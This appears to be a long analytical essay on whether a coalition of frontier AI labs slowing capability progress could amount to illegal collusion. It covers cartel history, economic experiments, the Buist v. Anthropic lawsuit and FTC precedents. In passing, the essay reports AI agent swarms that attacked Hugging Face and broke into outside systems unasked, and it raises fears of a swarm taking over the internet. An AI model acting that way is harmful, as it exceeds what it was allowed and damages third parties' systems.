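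The limit had a technical defence. A hotter filament gives more light for the same electricity but burns out sooner. A bulb run at 5% below its intended voltage lasts roughly twice as long, but it gives about 16% less light while using only about 8% less power. Customers who bought long-lived bulbs could therefore spend more on extra electricity than they saved on bulbs. In 1951 Britain's Monopolies and Restrictive Practices Commission rejected the allegation that the cartel had shortened bulb life to sell more bulbs, calling it misconceived. Electricity suppliers, the national standards body and most manufacturers had told the commission that 1,000 hours was the best compromise, and nobody had offered contrary evidence.

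The commission was probably right that 1,000 hours was a sensible standard, but that doesn't explain why companies needed to fine one another for exceeding it. Someone with a lamp at the top of a stairwell might have paid for a dimmer bulb that lasted 2,000 hours. A minimum life, with accurate labels for light output and power, would have protected customers without taking away that choice. Philips's complaint about sales also suggests that at least one member valued the limit for commercial reasons. Labs might likewise profit from setting a ceiling that independent experts consider reasonable.

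### From policing capability to policing prices

Tests at the Phoebus laboratory measured how long a bulb burned but could not show what a customer paid for it. Members policed their sales quotas through separate sales reports. Those sales statistics also exposed cheating on quality, whereas competition lawyers worry about information flowing the other way, from quality tests to the policing of sales.

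An AI auditor who reported only whether a lab had exceeded the ceiling would be even less use to a price cartel. Dean and Larsen's compute disclosures would reveal more, because they show how much computing power goes to customers. The secret discount in the earlier example would raise the customers' share from 40% to 50%, which would be noticeable even with an error of 6%. But the slowdown itself could also raise that share. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, capabilities research falls from 66% of computing power to 20%, and customers get 51%. A discount would be hard to spot during such a shift and easier to spot once the shares had settled.

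Embedded evaluators could learn more than any published figure shows. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. They would not need to see customer contracts. However, if the same organisation placed staff in two labs, it could learn both labs' launch plans. A careless remark could then reveal one lab's plans to the other, the kind of information that cartel secretaries used to pass between members deliberately.

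Labs have published commercially useful information even without an evaluator. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's loss figures showed competitors more clearly where it stood. Kaplan then released Anthropic's figures, "responding in kind". A plaintiff could cite that reciprocity as evidence of collusion, though both labs published to everyone and neither mentioned prices. Customers can also use the figures, since a business that knows Anthropic has a much better unreleased model may decide against a year-long contract for the current one.

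A coalition could also help labs punish price cuts. In 1990 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston showed how firms that meet in several markets can use the threat of retaliation in one to support collusion in another. The labs could threaten to abandon the ceiling if anyone cut prices. A price-cutter would then lose its collusive profit and also pay $20 million a quarter for its part in the new race. The required discount factor for price collusion would fall from 0.75 to 225/320, or about 0.70, which could matter in a close case. But the labs would still have to detect the discount, and a lab would struggle to justify to its staff dropping a safety limit because a rival had offered a customer 10% off.

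Enforcing a capability limit therefore gives labs only weak tools for policing prices, and auditors can weaken those tools further by limiting what they report. An auditor could publish the share of a lab's computing power that goes to capabilities research and combine all other uses into one figure. Rivals could then see that the lab was keeping to its limit without learning how much of its computing power served customers.

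## Whether cooperation on research spreads to prices

Labs might stop undercutting one another even if auditors gave them no information they could use to police prices, because people who keep one promise to each other may come to expect restraint in other things. Economists have looked for this effect in market experiments and among American companies that did research together. They have found it often enough to take the worry seriously, though mostly in conditions that only partly resemble a safety coalition.

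### Rivals that meet in several markets

*Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) identifies conditions under which meeting the same rivals in several markets helps firms collude. Suppose two labs sell both consumer subscriptions and business contracts, and each has a discount factor of 0.6 per quarter. Colluding earns a lab $10 million a quarter in each market, which has a present value of $25 million per market. Undercutting on subscriptions would earn $20 million once and nothing afterward, so neither lab does it. Undercutting on business contracts would earn $27 million, because discounts there stay hidden for longer, so collusion would fail if the labs competed only on contracts. But if undercutting in either market ended profits in both, a lab would give up $50 million to earn at most $47 million, so collusion would hold in both.

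Now suppose that cheating in either market ends collusion in both. A lab that cheats in one might as well cheat in the other, but it would gain $47 million and lose $50 million, so collusion holds in both markets. If the two markets were identical, linking them would change nothing, since the gain and the loss from cheating would both double.

Airlines seem to behave this way. According to *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?*, carriers that shared few routes did not cooperate on fares, while carriers that shared many coordinated almost perfectly. But extra contact made a difference only where contact was low or moderate. Frontier labs already compete in subscriptions, business access and coding agents, so a coalition that gave them one more way to retaliate might do little to help them coordinate on prices.

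### Colluding on one thing and competing on another

Firms that collude on price often compete harder in other ways, a pattern economists call semicollusion. Fershtman and Gandal (1994), in *Disadvantageous semicollusion*, showed that it can leave the firms worse off than ordinary competition. Steen and Sørgard (2009) describe the model in *Semicollusion*, their survey of this research. Two firms first build capacity and then set prices. If they collude on price, they share sales in proportion to their capacity.

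In the following example, 1,000 customers would take the product if it were free, and each $1 increase in price reduces that number by ten. Capacity costs $10 per customer, and there are no other costs.

| | Firms compete on both | Firms collude on price only |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $40 | $50 |
| Sales per firm | 300 | 250 |
| Capacity per firm | 300 | 625 |
| Profit per firm | $9,000 | $6,250 |

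When a cartel divides sales by capacity, each firm builds far more than it needs, because capacity is the only way to win a larger share of the profitable sales. Norway's three cement producers had a price cartel from 1927 that divided the home market this way. By the early 1960s the race to build plants had become so expensive that they were discussing a full merger.

The same thing happens when the firms compete on research. If labs colluded only on price, each new customer would be worth more to them, and they would probably race harder to build better models. A capability ceiling would stop that race and let them keep the profits from high prices. Steen and Sørgard mention the 1970 US ban on television advertising for tobacco as a possible precedent. The ban was meant to protect the public, but some economists think it also raised cigarette makers' profits by ending an expensive contest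 for customers.

This reasoning doesn't establish the reverse, that firms which hold back on research compete harder on price, though that would help the labs' defence. Labs that can't offer a better model may well try a lower price. But the extra effort in these economic models comes from a high profit on each sale, and a ceiling on capability doesn't create that by itself. Steen and Sørgard say that the effect of colluding on something other than price is much less obvious, and that it might lead to collusion on price as well.

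*A Dynamic Oligopoly with Collusion and Price Wars* models firms that differ and invest over time. In the model, collusion is hard to sustain when one firm falls behind its rivals' advances or when a low-quality competitor enters. A ceiling would also remove the first obstacle by helping weaker labs keep up, but it would not keep out cheap open-weight models.

### Students as rival sellers

Suetens (2008), in *Does R&D cooperation facilitate price collusion?*, ran the experiment closest to the labs' situation. At Tilburg University, 114 students acted as sellers in 57 fixed pairs. They set a price in each of 35 rounds, and every five rounds they chose how much to spend on research that lowered their costs. Some pairs could sign binding contracts on research spending, but none could discuss prices.

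Suetens measured prices on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the level that gives the pair the most profit.

| | Contracts unavailable | Contracts available, none signed | Contract signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research helps only the firm that pays for it | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Research helps both firms equally | 0.20 | −0.03 | 0.41 |

The first row is more relevant to a capability ceiling because the pairs that signed contracts were restraining research, as the labs would be. When research helps only the firm that pays for it, theory predicts that firms deciding together will cut their research almost by half. The pairs with contracts spent less on research than the theory predicts for firms deciding separately, and their prices still rose.

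But pairs chose whether to sign, so the more trusting ones may have both signed contracts and kept their prices high. Suetens partly addressed this by following 20 pairs that had a contract in some rounds but not others, and found that their prices were higher in the rounds with one. Still, a pair might have been more likely to sign when it was already getting on well, so the contract may have partly reflected trust. When pairs could sign a contract but didn't, their prices were sometimes lower than those of pairs that never had the option. Suetens suggests that the students were punishing each other for failing to agree. Labs whose safety talks broke down might also compete harder.

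A larger experiment found the effect only in some settings. Hinloopen, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Spillovers from legal cooperation to non-competitive prices*, had 580 students set prices in one market and then in another. In some groups, sellers could make a binding price agreement in the first market only. When pairs met once and then changed partners, the agreement raised the share of above-competitive prices in the second market from 40% to 63%. The agreement had no overall effect with three sellers, or when the same pair met repeatedly.

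The effect also disappeared if the agreement wasn't binding, or if sellers faced a different rival in the second market. Most of it came from students who cared about other people's earnings and were apparently returning a favour. A lab's chief executive may feel some obligation to a rival that has kept a safety promise, but a sales team with targets to meet probably won't.

Four labs that meet repeatedly look more like the groups in which Hinloopen and colleagues found no overall effect. This is only partly reassuring, because sellers who meet repeatedly can learn to keep prices high without an agreement. Hinloopen and colleagues describe an experiment by Normann and others in which firms that bought supplies together went on to collude on prices only if the group could exclude members. A coalition that can expel a lab for breaking a safety rule would meet that condition.

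*An Experiment on Innovation and Collusion* (Smyth, 2019) tests what happens when innovation becomes harder, which neither of the two main experiments does. It put 240 students in groups of four. In each of 25 periods, students could pay for attempts at a new product. Anyone who succeeded had a monopoly for that period, while the others competed to sell a standard product and could chat freely about prices. Each attempt had a 5% chance of success in some groups and 15% or 25% in others.

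Prices for the standard product should have been the same in all groups. But at one of the two universities, when all four students were selling it, the average price was $8.62 where innovation was hard and $8.44 where it was easier. The competitive price was $8.25, and a monopolist would have charged $9.26. Across both universities, the difference was statistically significant for four sellers, weaker for three and absent for two. Smyth's explanation is that students who rarely innovated spent more time selling the same product to the same buyers, and so got better at keeping the price up.

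This supports the concern that labs under a long ceiling would learn to collude. However, the students in Smyth's experiment could openly agree on prices, which would be a crime for the labs, so the experiment shows how a lack of innovation helps people collude when they are already talking about prices. Smyth also found that 37 of 50 price-fixing conspiracies in American manufacturing were in industries that spent less than average on research. Successful price-fixers may have cut their research, so this doesn't show whether the low spending or the price-fixing came first.

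### Research ventures between American companies

A 1984 US law gave companies milder antitrust treatment if they registered their joint research with the government. Companies registered hundreds of research ventures, many of which included direct competitors. Economists have used these records to study whether companies joined partly to collude.

*Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* (Sovinsky, 2022) examines whether companies became less likely to join research ventures when collusion became riskier. In 1993 the Justice Department made immunity automatic for the first company to confess to price-fixing before an investigation began. It soon offered similar protection to individual employees. The change made it more likely that a partner in a cartel would confess, but had no obvious effect on the benefits of research. If companies joined ventures only for the research,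 they should have kept joining at the same rate.

The probability of joining a venture fell by an average of 41% among computer and semiconductor makers, 34% among telecommunications companies and 33% among oil refiners. For the computer and semiconductor group, the estimates ranged from 21% to 90% depending on how Sovinsky defined the market. In an earlier version of the study, the average fall was 30%.

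Some of the fall may have had other causes. Fines rose sharply in the same years, and honest companies may have avoided meeting competitors for fear of being wrongly accused. Sovinsky also cites theoretical work in which joint research makes collusion harder or lowers prices. The results apply only partly to AI labs. Two labs that had tacitly stopped undercutting each other would have committed no crime, so they would have no use for immunity, and a stricter policy on confessions would not deter them.

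*Collusion through Joint R&D* (Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts, 2010; final version 2014) used market shares instead. A venture's members should take sales from outside firms if the venture lowers their costs, but lose sales to those firms if they use it to raise prices. The study covered 785 ventures registered between 1985 and 1999.

Joining a venture made no significant difference on average. Companies that joined only with firms from other industries gained 3.4 percentage points of market share over three years. What happened among direct competitors depended on how many of them a company was linked to through all its ventures:

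| Network of direct competitors | Average share of competitors linked | Change in market share, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 2% | +0.4, not significant |
| Medium | 9% | −0.9, weakly significant |
| Large | 39% | −2.8, significant |

Duso and colleagues found that companies in medium and large networks of non-competitors gained market share, which makes the explanation that big networks are simply badly run less likely. They estimate that a network becomes a concern once it links a company to about 18% of its direct competitors. A coalition of nearly all the frontier labs would be far above that share.

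The ventures pooled research, whereas a capability ceiling restrains it. Pooling gives members a cost advantage that partly hides the effect of collusion on their market shares. Labs under a ceiling would get no such advantage, and might lose customers to outsiders who were catching up, even if they competed fiercely on price. The market-share test would then wrongly indicate collusion, so any test for AI labs has to use prices.

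### What softer competition between AI labs would look like

So far there is no sign that cooperation on research has spread to prices. The summer price cuts continued after the slowdown statements of September 2026, and Kharazian found a 21% monthly fall in the average price per million tokens in November.

That average can mislead because it depends on which models customers choose. Suppose they buy half their tokens from a model that costs $10 per million and half from one that costs $2, for an average of $6. If the more expensive model's share drops to 30%, the average falls 27% to $4.40, even though no lab has changed its prices. A better measure would track the price of a fixed level of capability, accounting for discounts and cached text.

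Falling prices can also hide weaker competition. Token prices were already dropping in 2025, so a further fall doesn't prove that competition is as strong as before. If computing costs halved and prices fell by only a tenth, customers would be missing out on much of the price cut that competition would normally bring. The useful comparison is with how fast prices would have fallen without the cooperation on research.

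Subscription prices need a similar correction for changes in usage limits. If a lab keeps its plan at $20 a month but cuts the usage limit by a fifth, customers who use their full allowance pay 25% more per request. Labs often change limits without changing the price, so a record of subscription prices alone would not show these changes in the price per request.

Comparing the labs' prices with those of open-weight models is one way to distinguish collusion from other causes of high prices. Many companies can host the same open model, so none of them can charge much more than it costs to run. If a chip shortage makes AI more expensive, the hosts' prices should rise along with the labs'.

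| Cause | Labs' prices | Hosts' prices for open models | Use of labs' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softer competition between labs | Rise, or fall more slowly | Little change | Grows more slowly |
| Scarce computing power | Rise | Rise | Grows more slowly |
| More demand for AI in general | Rise | Rise | Grows faster |
| More demand for the best models only | Rise | Little change | Grows faster |

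Suppose a lab charges $10 for an amount of text that costs it $4 to produce, while a host charges $2 for the same amount from an open model. If a shortage raises computing costs by a quarter, the host's price should rise to about $2.50 and the lab's cost to $5. The shortage would explain an increase in the lab's price to $11. If the lab charged $14 instead, the other $3 would need a different explanation.

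The comparison is harder under a capability ceiling. As open models catch up, the labs should have to lower their prices to keep customers, so even an unchanged price could be a warning sign. List prices also don't show negotiated discounts. Woolf, Kharazian and Menlo Ventures track prices and spending but don't test for collusion. A proper test would probably need private contracts that only a court or competition authority could demand.

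The pace of launches is even harder to judge. The same-day launches soon after the September statements don't look like a slowdown, and Anthropic announced its training delay too late in November to have affected launches by early December. A lab might also delay a launch to test a model more carefully or because it is short of chips.

Suppose each of the four labs in the invented coalition normally launches four models a year, at random times. Together they would average eight launches every six months. A fall to four would be weak evidence of a slowdown, because four or fewer launches would occur by chance about 10% of the time. A fall from sixteen to eight over a full year would be much better evidence, because eight or fewer would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. Real launches are probably more regular than this, which would make a slowdown somewhat easier to detect.

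The coalition could make such tests easier by introducing its three measures at different times. If the labs began giving notice of launches in January and exchanging training plans in July, economists could look for a change in prices after each date, as Rysman did with the suspended Agri Stats reports. They would still need to allow for changes in computing costs, but would have a better chance of identifying which measure, if any, was raising prices.

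## The September 2026 slowdown statements and the lawsuit against them

The real labs have not adopted the three measures on separate dates that an economist could compare. Over four days in September 2026, their leaders published an essay and some short statements, and three days later four subscribers sued them for conspiring to slow down. The main dispute is whether the executives made an agreement or only expressed the same opinion in public.

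### Four days in September

The sequence began on September 12, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI companies must slow how quickly they make their models more capable. Amodei thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Two things had since changed. AI had advanced much faster from about the summer of 2026, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet.

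The essay proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier lab admits embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone.
2. Frontier labs in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination in the second step would be legally difficult and would need government support. He asked the US government to mediate the talks, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The Trump administration later dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

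Rivals replied the same day, according to the plaintiffs' account as reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026). Within about an hour, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, reposted the proposal with the words "Dario is right." Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and committed OpenAI to the first step. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the essay the right path forward and connected it to an industry standards body he had proposed two months earlier.

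On September 14 Altman said AI progress should be slower than it could be. He also welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but, Huamani reports, thought OpenAI could start work on reassuring people without a new law or an exemption. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed the next day that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

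### *Buist v. Anthropic*

The subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18 in the federal court for the Northern District of California (*Buist v. Anthropic, PBC*). According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, the plaintiffs live in Florida and California and pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They want to represent paying subscribers to those services nationwide.

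The plaintiffs make a single claim, under section 1 of the Sherman Act. They allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and that this agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public." They seek triple damages, an order against the coordination, and a jury trial.

In July, senior staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs also allege that a working group of company representatives had met regularly in private since then, and they treat Lehane's remark as confirmation. But as Stan points out, they have no internal documents, minutes or confidential witnesses. They rely entirely on press reports and executives' public statements.

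The plaintiffs accept that any lab may slow down by itself, and that the labs may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. They object to labs that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", in the words Huamani quotes. They don't accuse the companies of inventing the danger, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that private agreements between profit-seeking companies would make AI more dangerous.

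By October 3 the plaintiffs had served all four companies, and none had responded. Their responses were due on October 14 and 15, and the court scheduled an initial case conference before Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins for December 23.

### Whether public statements can form an agreement

Companies can make an illegal agreement without a contract or a secret meeting. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of two Texas cinema chains sent the same letter to eight film distributors, demanding that they make cheaper cinemas charge a minimum price for films the chains had already shown. The letter named all eight recipients, so each distributor knew that the others had received the demand. Each also knew that it would lose business if it complied alone. They largely complied, and the US Supreme Court held that no further evidence of an agreement was necessary because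 they had known of the plan and taken part in it.

Making an agreement public doesn't protect it either, at least in the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind the court hearing *Buist*. In 1990 the Ninth Circuit's court of appeals considered a case about oil companies that had publicly announced changes to their wholesale prices. It decided that whether an exchange of information was public or private should not settle whether it was legal. It allowed a jury to consider the announcements as evidence of collusion, because some of them seemed to have little use except to inform competitors.

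In an earlier case, *Esco Corporation v. United States* (1965), the same court imagined four competitors at a meeting. One says it will charge a certain price and that the others may do as they like. A second and a third announce the same price, a fourth says nothing, and all four then charge it. The court thought a jury could, but need not, find an agreement in this. The September posts resemble the announcements in that example, but *Buist* lacks the matching conduct that followed them, because none of the companies had visibly slowed down six days after the essay.

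The plaintiffs do not need to prove parallel conduct if the posts themselves show an agreement, as a signed contract would. That argument depends heavily on a few sentences, most of which have an innocent interpretation.

| Statement | Reading that helps the plaintiffs | Innocent reading |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: coordinated pacing need not cost labs their commercial advantage | Slowing down is profitable if every rival joins | A lab shouldn't lose its place by taking time over safety |
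| Amodei: certain safety conversations need a waiver | The labs knew that coordinating was risky | The labs wanted permission before doing anything doubtful |
| Altman: OpenAI need not wait for an exemption | OpenAI went ahead regardless | OpenAI meant safety work that needs no exemption |
| Lehane: the labs had worked together for weeks | They were already coordinating their pace | They were working on tests or security |

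Both readings of the first statement are plausible. In the sentence the plaintiffs quote, Amodei was explaining how developers could find time for alignment research without giving up their commercial advantage "or the United States' lead in AI". A safety motive is obvious from the context. But the essay also describes what makes collusion attractive, since a firm that holds back loses customers unless its rivals hold back too.

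The argument based on the waiver request is weaker. Asking for permission to do something is different from doing it, and US law generally protects companies that jointly lobby the government. A judge may still let a jury hear about the request as evidence of what the companies intended. Altman's refusal to wait is more useful to the plaintiffs, although the sentence was about giving people confidence in safety and contained no promise to slow down.

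The evidence also differs between defendants. Lehane named only Anthropic and Google DeepMind as partners, and the July signatories that the plaintiffs mention came from those two companies and OpenAI. Most of the reported case against SpaceXAI is Musk's three-word post. A court could dismiss the claim against SpaceXAI and let the claims against the other defendants continue.

### Watching a rival and talking to it

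The labs' most natural defence is that they may lawfully respond to what they see each other do. If a petrol station owner may lawfully keep a high price after seeing the price across the road, a lab may lawfully spend six more weeks on testing after seeing a competitor do so. In *Brooke Group* the Supreme Court accepted that firms recognise their interdependence and act on it. It would be odd to let firms do this to raise prices but not to test for dangerous behaviour.

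This is a good defence as long as the labs only watch each other. It would cover Anthropic announcing a delay and OpenAI independently deciding that it could delay too, but not a meeting at which each assured the other that it would delay. A working group that had met since July gave the companies a chance to exchange such assurances. If they did, the September posts might be the public part of a private understanding.

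However, the Ninth Circuit held in a 2015 case about guitar makers that attending trade association meetings where companies exchange information and advocate strategies does not by itself suggest an illegal agreement. Labs have plenty to discuss besides pace. Agents from several companies had broken into outside systems that summer, and engineers who compared notes on how to contain them would not have restrained competition. What the working group discussed therefore matters more than anything Musk or Hassabis posted, but the plaintiffs probably can't find out unless the case reaches discovery.

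Two airline cases show how far a complaint based largely on public statements can get. In October 2008 the head of AirTran told stock analysts that the airline was ready to charge for a first checked bag but had held off mainly because Delta, its largest competitor in Atlanta, had no such fee. Delta announced one about two weeks later, and AirTran followed within days. A judge allowed a lawsuit by passengers to proceed, but after years of discovery the airlines won without a trial, and an appeals court upheld that decision in 2018.

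The other case, filed in 2015, was about output. Passengers alleged that American, Delta, Southwest and United had limited the number of seats they flew, and pointed to executives who had publicly urged "capacity discipline" on the industry. In 2016 a judge refused to dismiss the case. Southwest later settled for $15 million and American for $45 million, without admitting wrongdoing. Those passengers could point to years of restrained seat growth, while the *Buist* plaintiffs sued before the labs had time to restrain anything.

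### What the labs would have agreed to

Altman committed OpenAI to embedded evaluators, the only part of Amodei's plan that any rival accepted in specific terms. A lab that lets outsiders inspect its work can still train and release models as quickly as before. Nobody named a rate of progress, a limit on training, a start date or a duration, and Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

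An economist would doubt that such a vague understanding could work, because no launch would have counted as a deviation from it. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic both released cheaper models on September 22, and neither could have accused the other of violating it.

However, an agreement among competitors to hold back output can be illegal before they settle the quantities, and even if they never carry it out. The plaintiffs could argue that the companies agreed on the principle in September and left the numbers to the working group. They could add that the evaluators were part of the scheme, because Amodei called them the key step for verifying any commitment on pace. On that argument, the evaluators would be there to check compliance with limits the companies had not yet set. But a lab might also want evaluators simply to catch its own mistakes, and Anthropic promised to admit them whether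 or not others did. To prove more than a shared wish to slow down, the plaintiffs would probably need to show that somebody promised to train or release less.

A limit on the rate of progress could also preserve the leading lab's advantage, whereas under a fixed capability ceiling its rival would eventually catch up. Suppose the leader's best model scores 6 points more than the rival's on a capability index, and both labs gain 3 points a month. The rival needs two months to reach the leader's current score. If both slow to 1.5 points a month, it needs four. The leader is still 6 points ahead, has twice as long to sell each model before the rival matches it, and might pay for only half as many new ones.

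This partly supports a complaint about who proposed the slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race. Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) and call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. But labs further behind would have much less reason to agree to a rate limit, because they would need longer to catch up. Altman and Hassabis supported the essay anyway. They may have expected savings on training to make up for the delay, or they may have believed what they said about the danger. Developers outside the agreement would also keep gaining 3 points a month, so the leader's advantage wouldn't last.

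### Whether subscribers have lost anything

The plaintiffs claim that subscribers were overcharged even though prices stayed the same, whereas antitrust plaintiffs usually point to a price increase. They argue that subscribers pay for future improvements as well as today's model, so a subscription loses value if the improvements slow down. They call this lost value a quality-adjusted overcharge.

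In principle that is a real economic loss, unlike the harm from smog that the Ninth Circuit refused to count. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month, and an agreement delays a better model from January to March. Suppose also that people would have paid only $16 for the old model once the better one was on sale. The subscriber has overpaid by $4 a month for two months, or $8, which becomes $24 after tripling. Ten million such subscribers could claim $240 million.

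Every number in that calculation depends on what would have happened without the agreement, so the plaintiffs would have to show when each model would have launched and what the labs would have charged. They would also have to exclude any delay that a lab would have chosen on its own. If the lab would have spent one of the two months on tests anyway, the overcharge falls from $8 to $4.

The plaintiffs concede that development takes months and that no effect had reached products on sale when they sued. They argue that the agreement had already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release. This may not be enough for damages, which section 4 of the Clayton Act provides for people who have been injured. Section 16 allows injunctions against *threatened* loss, so the plaintiffs' request for an injunction is less premature.

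Such an order might not help subscribers much. A court could forbid the four companies from coordinating their pace, but it probably wouldn't order any of them to train a model sooner. The plaintiffs accept that each company could still go slowly on its own.

### Invitations to collude

If Amodei made an offer and nobody accepted it, there was no agreement and section 1 does not apply. But the offer itself could still violate section 5. The FTC treats an invitation to collude, which is a proposal to a competitor to stop competing, as an unfair method of competition even if the competitor ignores it. It reasons that such proposals are dangerous, seldom serve any useful purpose, and may succeed without leaving proof of acceptance.

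The closest precedent is the FTC's case against Valassis. In 2004 Valassis and News America were the only two companies printing the coupon booklets that came with American Sunday newspapers, and a price war had hurt both. On a call with stock analysts that July, the head of Valassis said that the company would stop trying to win back its lost market share. It would quote News America's customers prices well above the current level while defending its own customers. If News America kept competing for those customers, Valassis would return to the price war. The FTC brought its case in 2006, and Valassis settled. The FTC did not allege that News America had agreed to the plan. It argued that Valassis had no legitimate business reason to reveal so much detail, since analysts could have understood the new strategy without it.

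U-Haul, which rents out moving trucks, used private and public messages. According to the FTC's 2010 complaint, U-Haul's chief executive told managers to raise rates for one-way rentals and to let Budget, a competitor, know. On a call with analysts in February 2008, he said U-Haul would keep its higher rates for a while longer to give Budget time to follow. U-Haul also settled, so neither case tested the FTC's theory in court. But a U-Haul customer who claimed to have paid the higher rates sued under Massachusetts consumer law, and a federal appeals court let the lawsuit proceed in 2012.

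An invitation can also break section 2 of the Sherman Act, which covers attempts to monopolise. In 1982 the head of American Airlines telephoned the head of Braniff and proposed that Braniff raise its fares by 20%, promising that American would follow the next morning. The head of Braniff recorded the call and gave the tape to the Justice Department. The two airlines carried about three-quarters of the passengers at their shared hub in Dallas. An appeals court held in 1984 that the proposal could be an attempt to monopolise because acceptance would have given the airlines immediate control of the market.

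Amodei's September essay has some of the same features. The head of a leading company publicly addressed its rivals, explained why none of them could easily hold back alone, and proposed that they do so together. But the essay contained no price, no division of customers and no threat. Amodei was also obviously trying to persuade governments and the public, not just OpenAI, and Valassis had no comparable excuse. Under the Ethyl decision, the FTC would probably lose if the safety purpose was sincere.

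In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This statement is closer to Valassis in form because it specified what rivals had to do and what Anthropic would do in return. Its safety purpose is as clear as the September essay's, but a lawyer would still prefer the company to announce what it will do without saying what it expects from others.

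### Anthropic's delays of November 30

Amodei mostly followed that advice in his second essay. He proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and announced "voluntary and unilateral" steps towards them. The list below gives three of these steps and their likely effects.

| Anthropic's step | Effect on customers | What rivals learn |
|---|---|---|
| Delay pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January | A better model probably arrives later | The earliest date for Anthropic's next large run |
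| Pause general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve | Most customers wait for the newest models | What the launch depends on, but no date |
| Wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | None directly | Very little |

The training delay was meant mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. None of the three steps depends on a competitor doing the same. Customers lose something, as they would in a joint slowdown, but section 1 doesn't forbid a company from offering less than it could.

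Although Anthropic called the delay unilateral, the plaintiffs could present it as the company's first step in carrying out the September agreement. They might say that a lab in a close race would give up six weeks only if it expected its competitors to hold back too. Anthropic could reasonably answer that a company that fears the theft of its next model has its own reason to improve security before training it. The plaintiffs' argument would be harder to answer if OpenAI and Google soon announced delays of similar length without comparable reasons.

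Amodei also changed the wording of the plan between the two essays. In September the second step was for frontier companies to coordinate, with government support for the legally difficult parts. In November he summarised it as democratic governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI. The subscribers had sued in the meantime, though there is no evidence that the lawsuit caused the change. The companies would face much less legal risk if the law set the pace than if they agreed on it themselves.

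A lab that delays training alone can lose six weeks to its rivals and may give society little extra time. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's training delay of at least 42 days would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research during the delay, and its competitors are free to continue all their work. The forecast doesn't measure what Anthropic might gain in security and alignment, which was the delay's stated purpose.

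## Safety as a justification for restraining competition

Anthropic's November delays needed no antitrust defence, because Anthropic acted alone. If the four labs in the hypothetical coalition agreed on similar delays, they would have to justify the agreement, and would naturally argue that it protects the public. Economists take that argument seriously, but US courts usually refuse to consider it, and EU law accepts it only under conditions that would be hard for a capability ceiling to meet.

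### The collective action argument

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argued that competition can push AI companies to take less care than they themselves would like. All three worked at OpenAI, which had an interest in the conclusion. Extended to a capability ceiling, the argument runs as follows:

1. Racing makes each lab cut back on safety.
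2. No lab can stop alone, because the others would overtake it.
3. Much of the harm from an unsafe model falls on people who neither make it nor buy it.
4. A joint limit therefore corrects a failure that competition causes.

Askell and colleagues call the race a collective action problem, meaning that every member of a group would gain if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. The table shows this with invented payoffs for two labs, with lab A's payoff listed first.

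| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| A cuts corners | 12, 0 | 4, 4 |

A earns more by cutting corners whatever B does: 12 instead of 10 if B does not cut corners, and 4 instead of 0 if B does. B is in the same position, so both cut corners and earn 4 each, when they could have earned 10 each if neither had.

Now suppose courts make any lab that cuts corners pay 3 in damages. Cutting corners then earns A 9 if B is careful and 1 if B isn't. If *p* is the probability that B is careful, A should be careful when 10*p* > 9*p* + (1 − *p*), or when *p* is above one half. If the damages rise to 4, A doesn't need to trust B, because being careful never earns A less than cutting corners.

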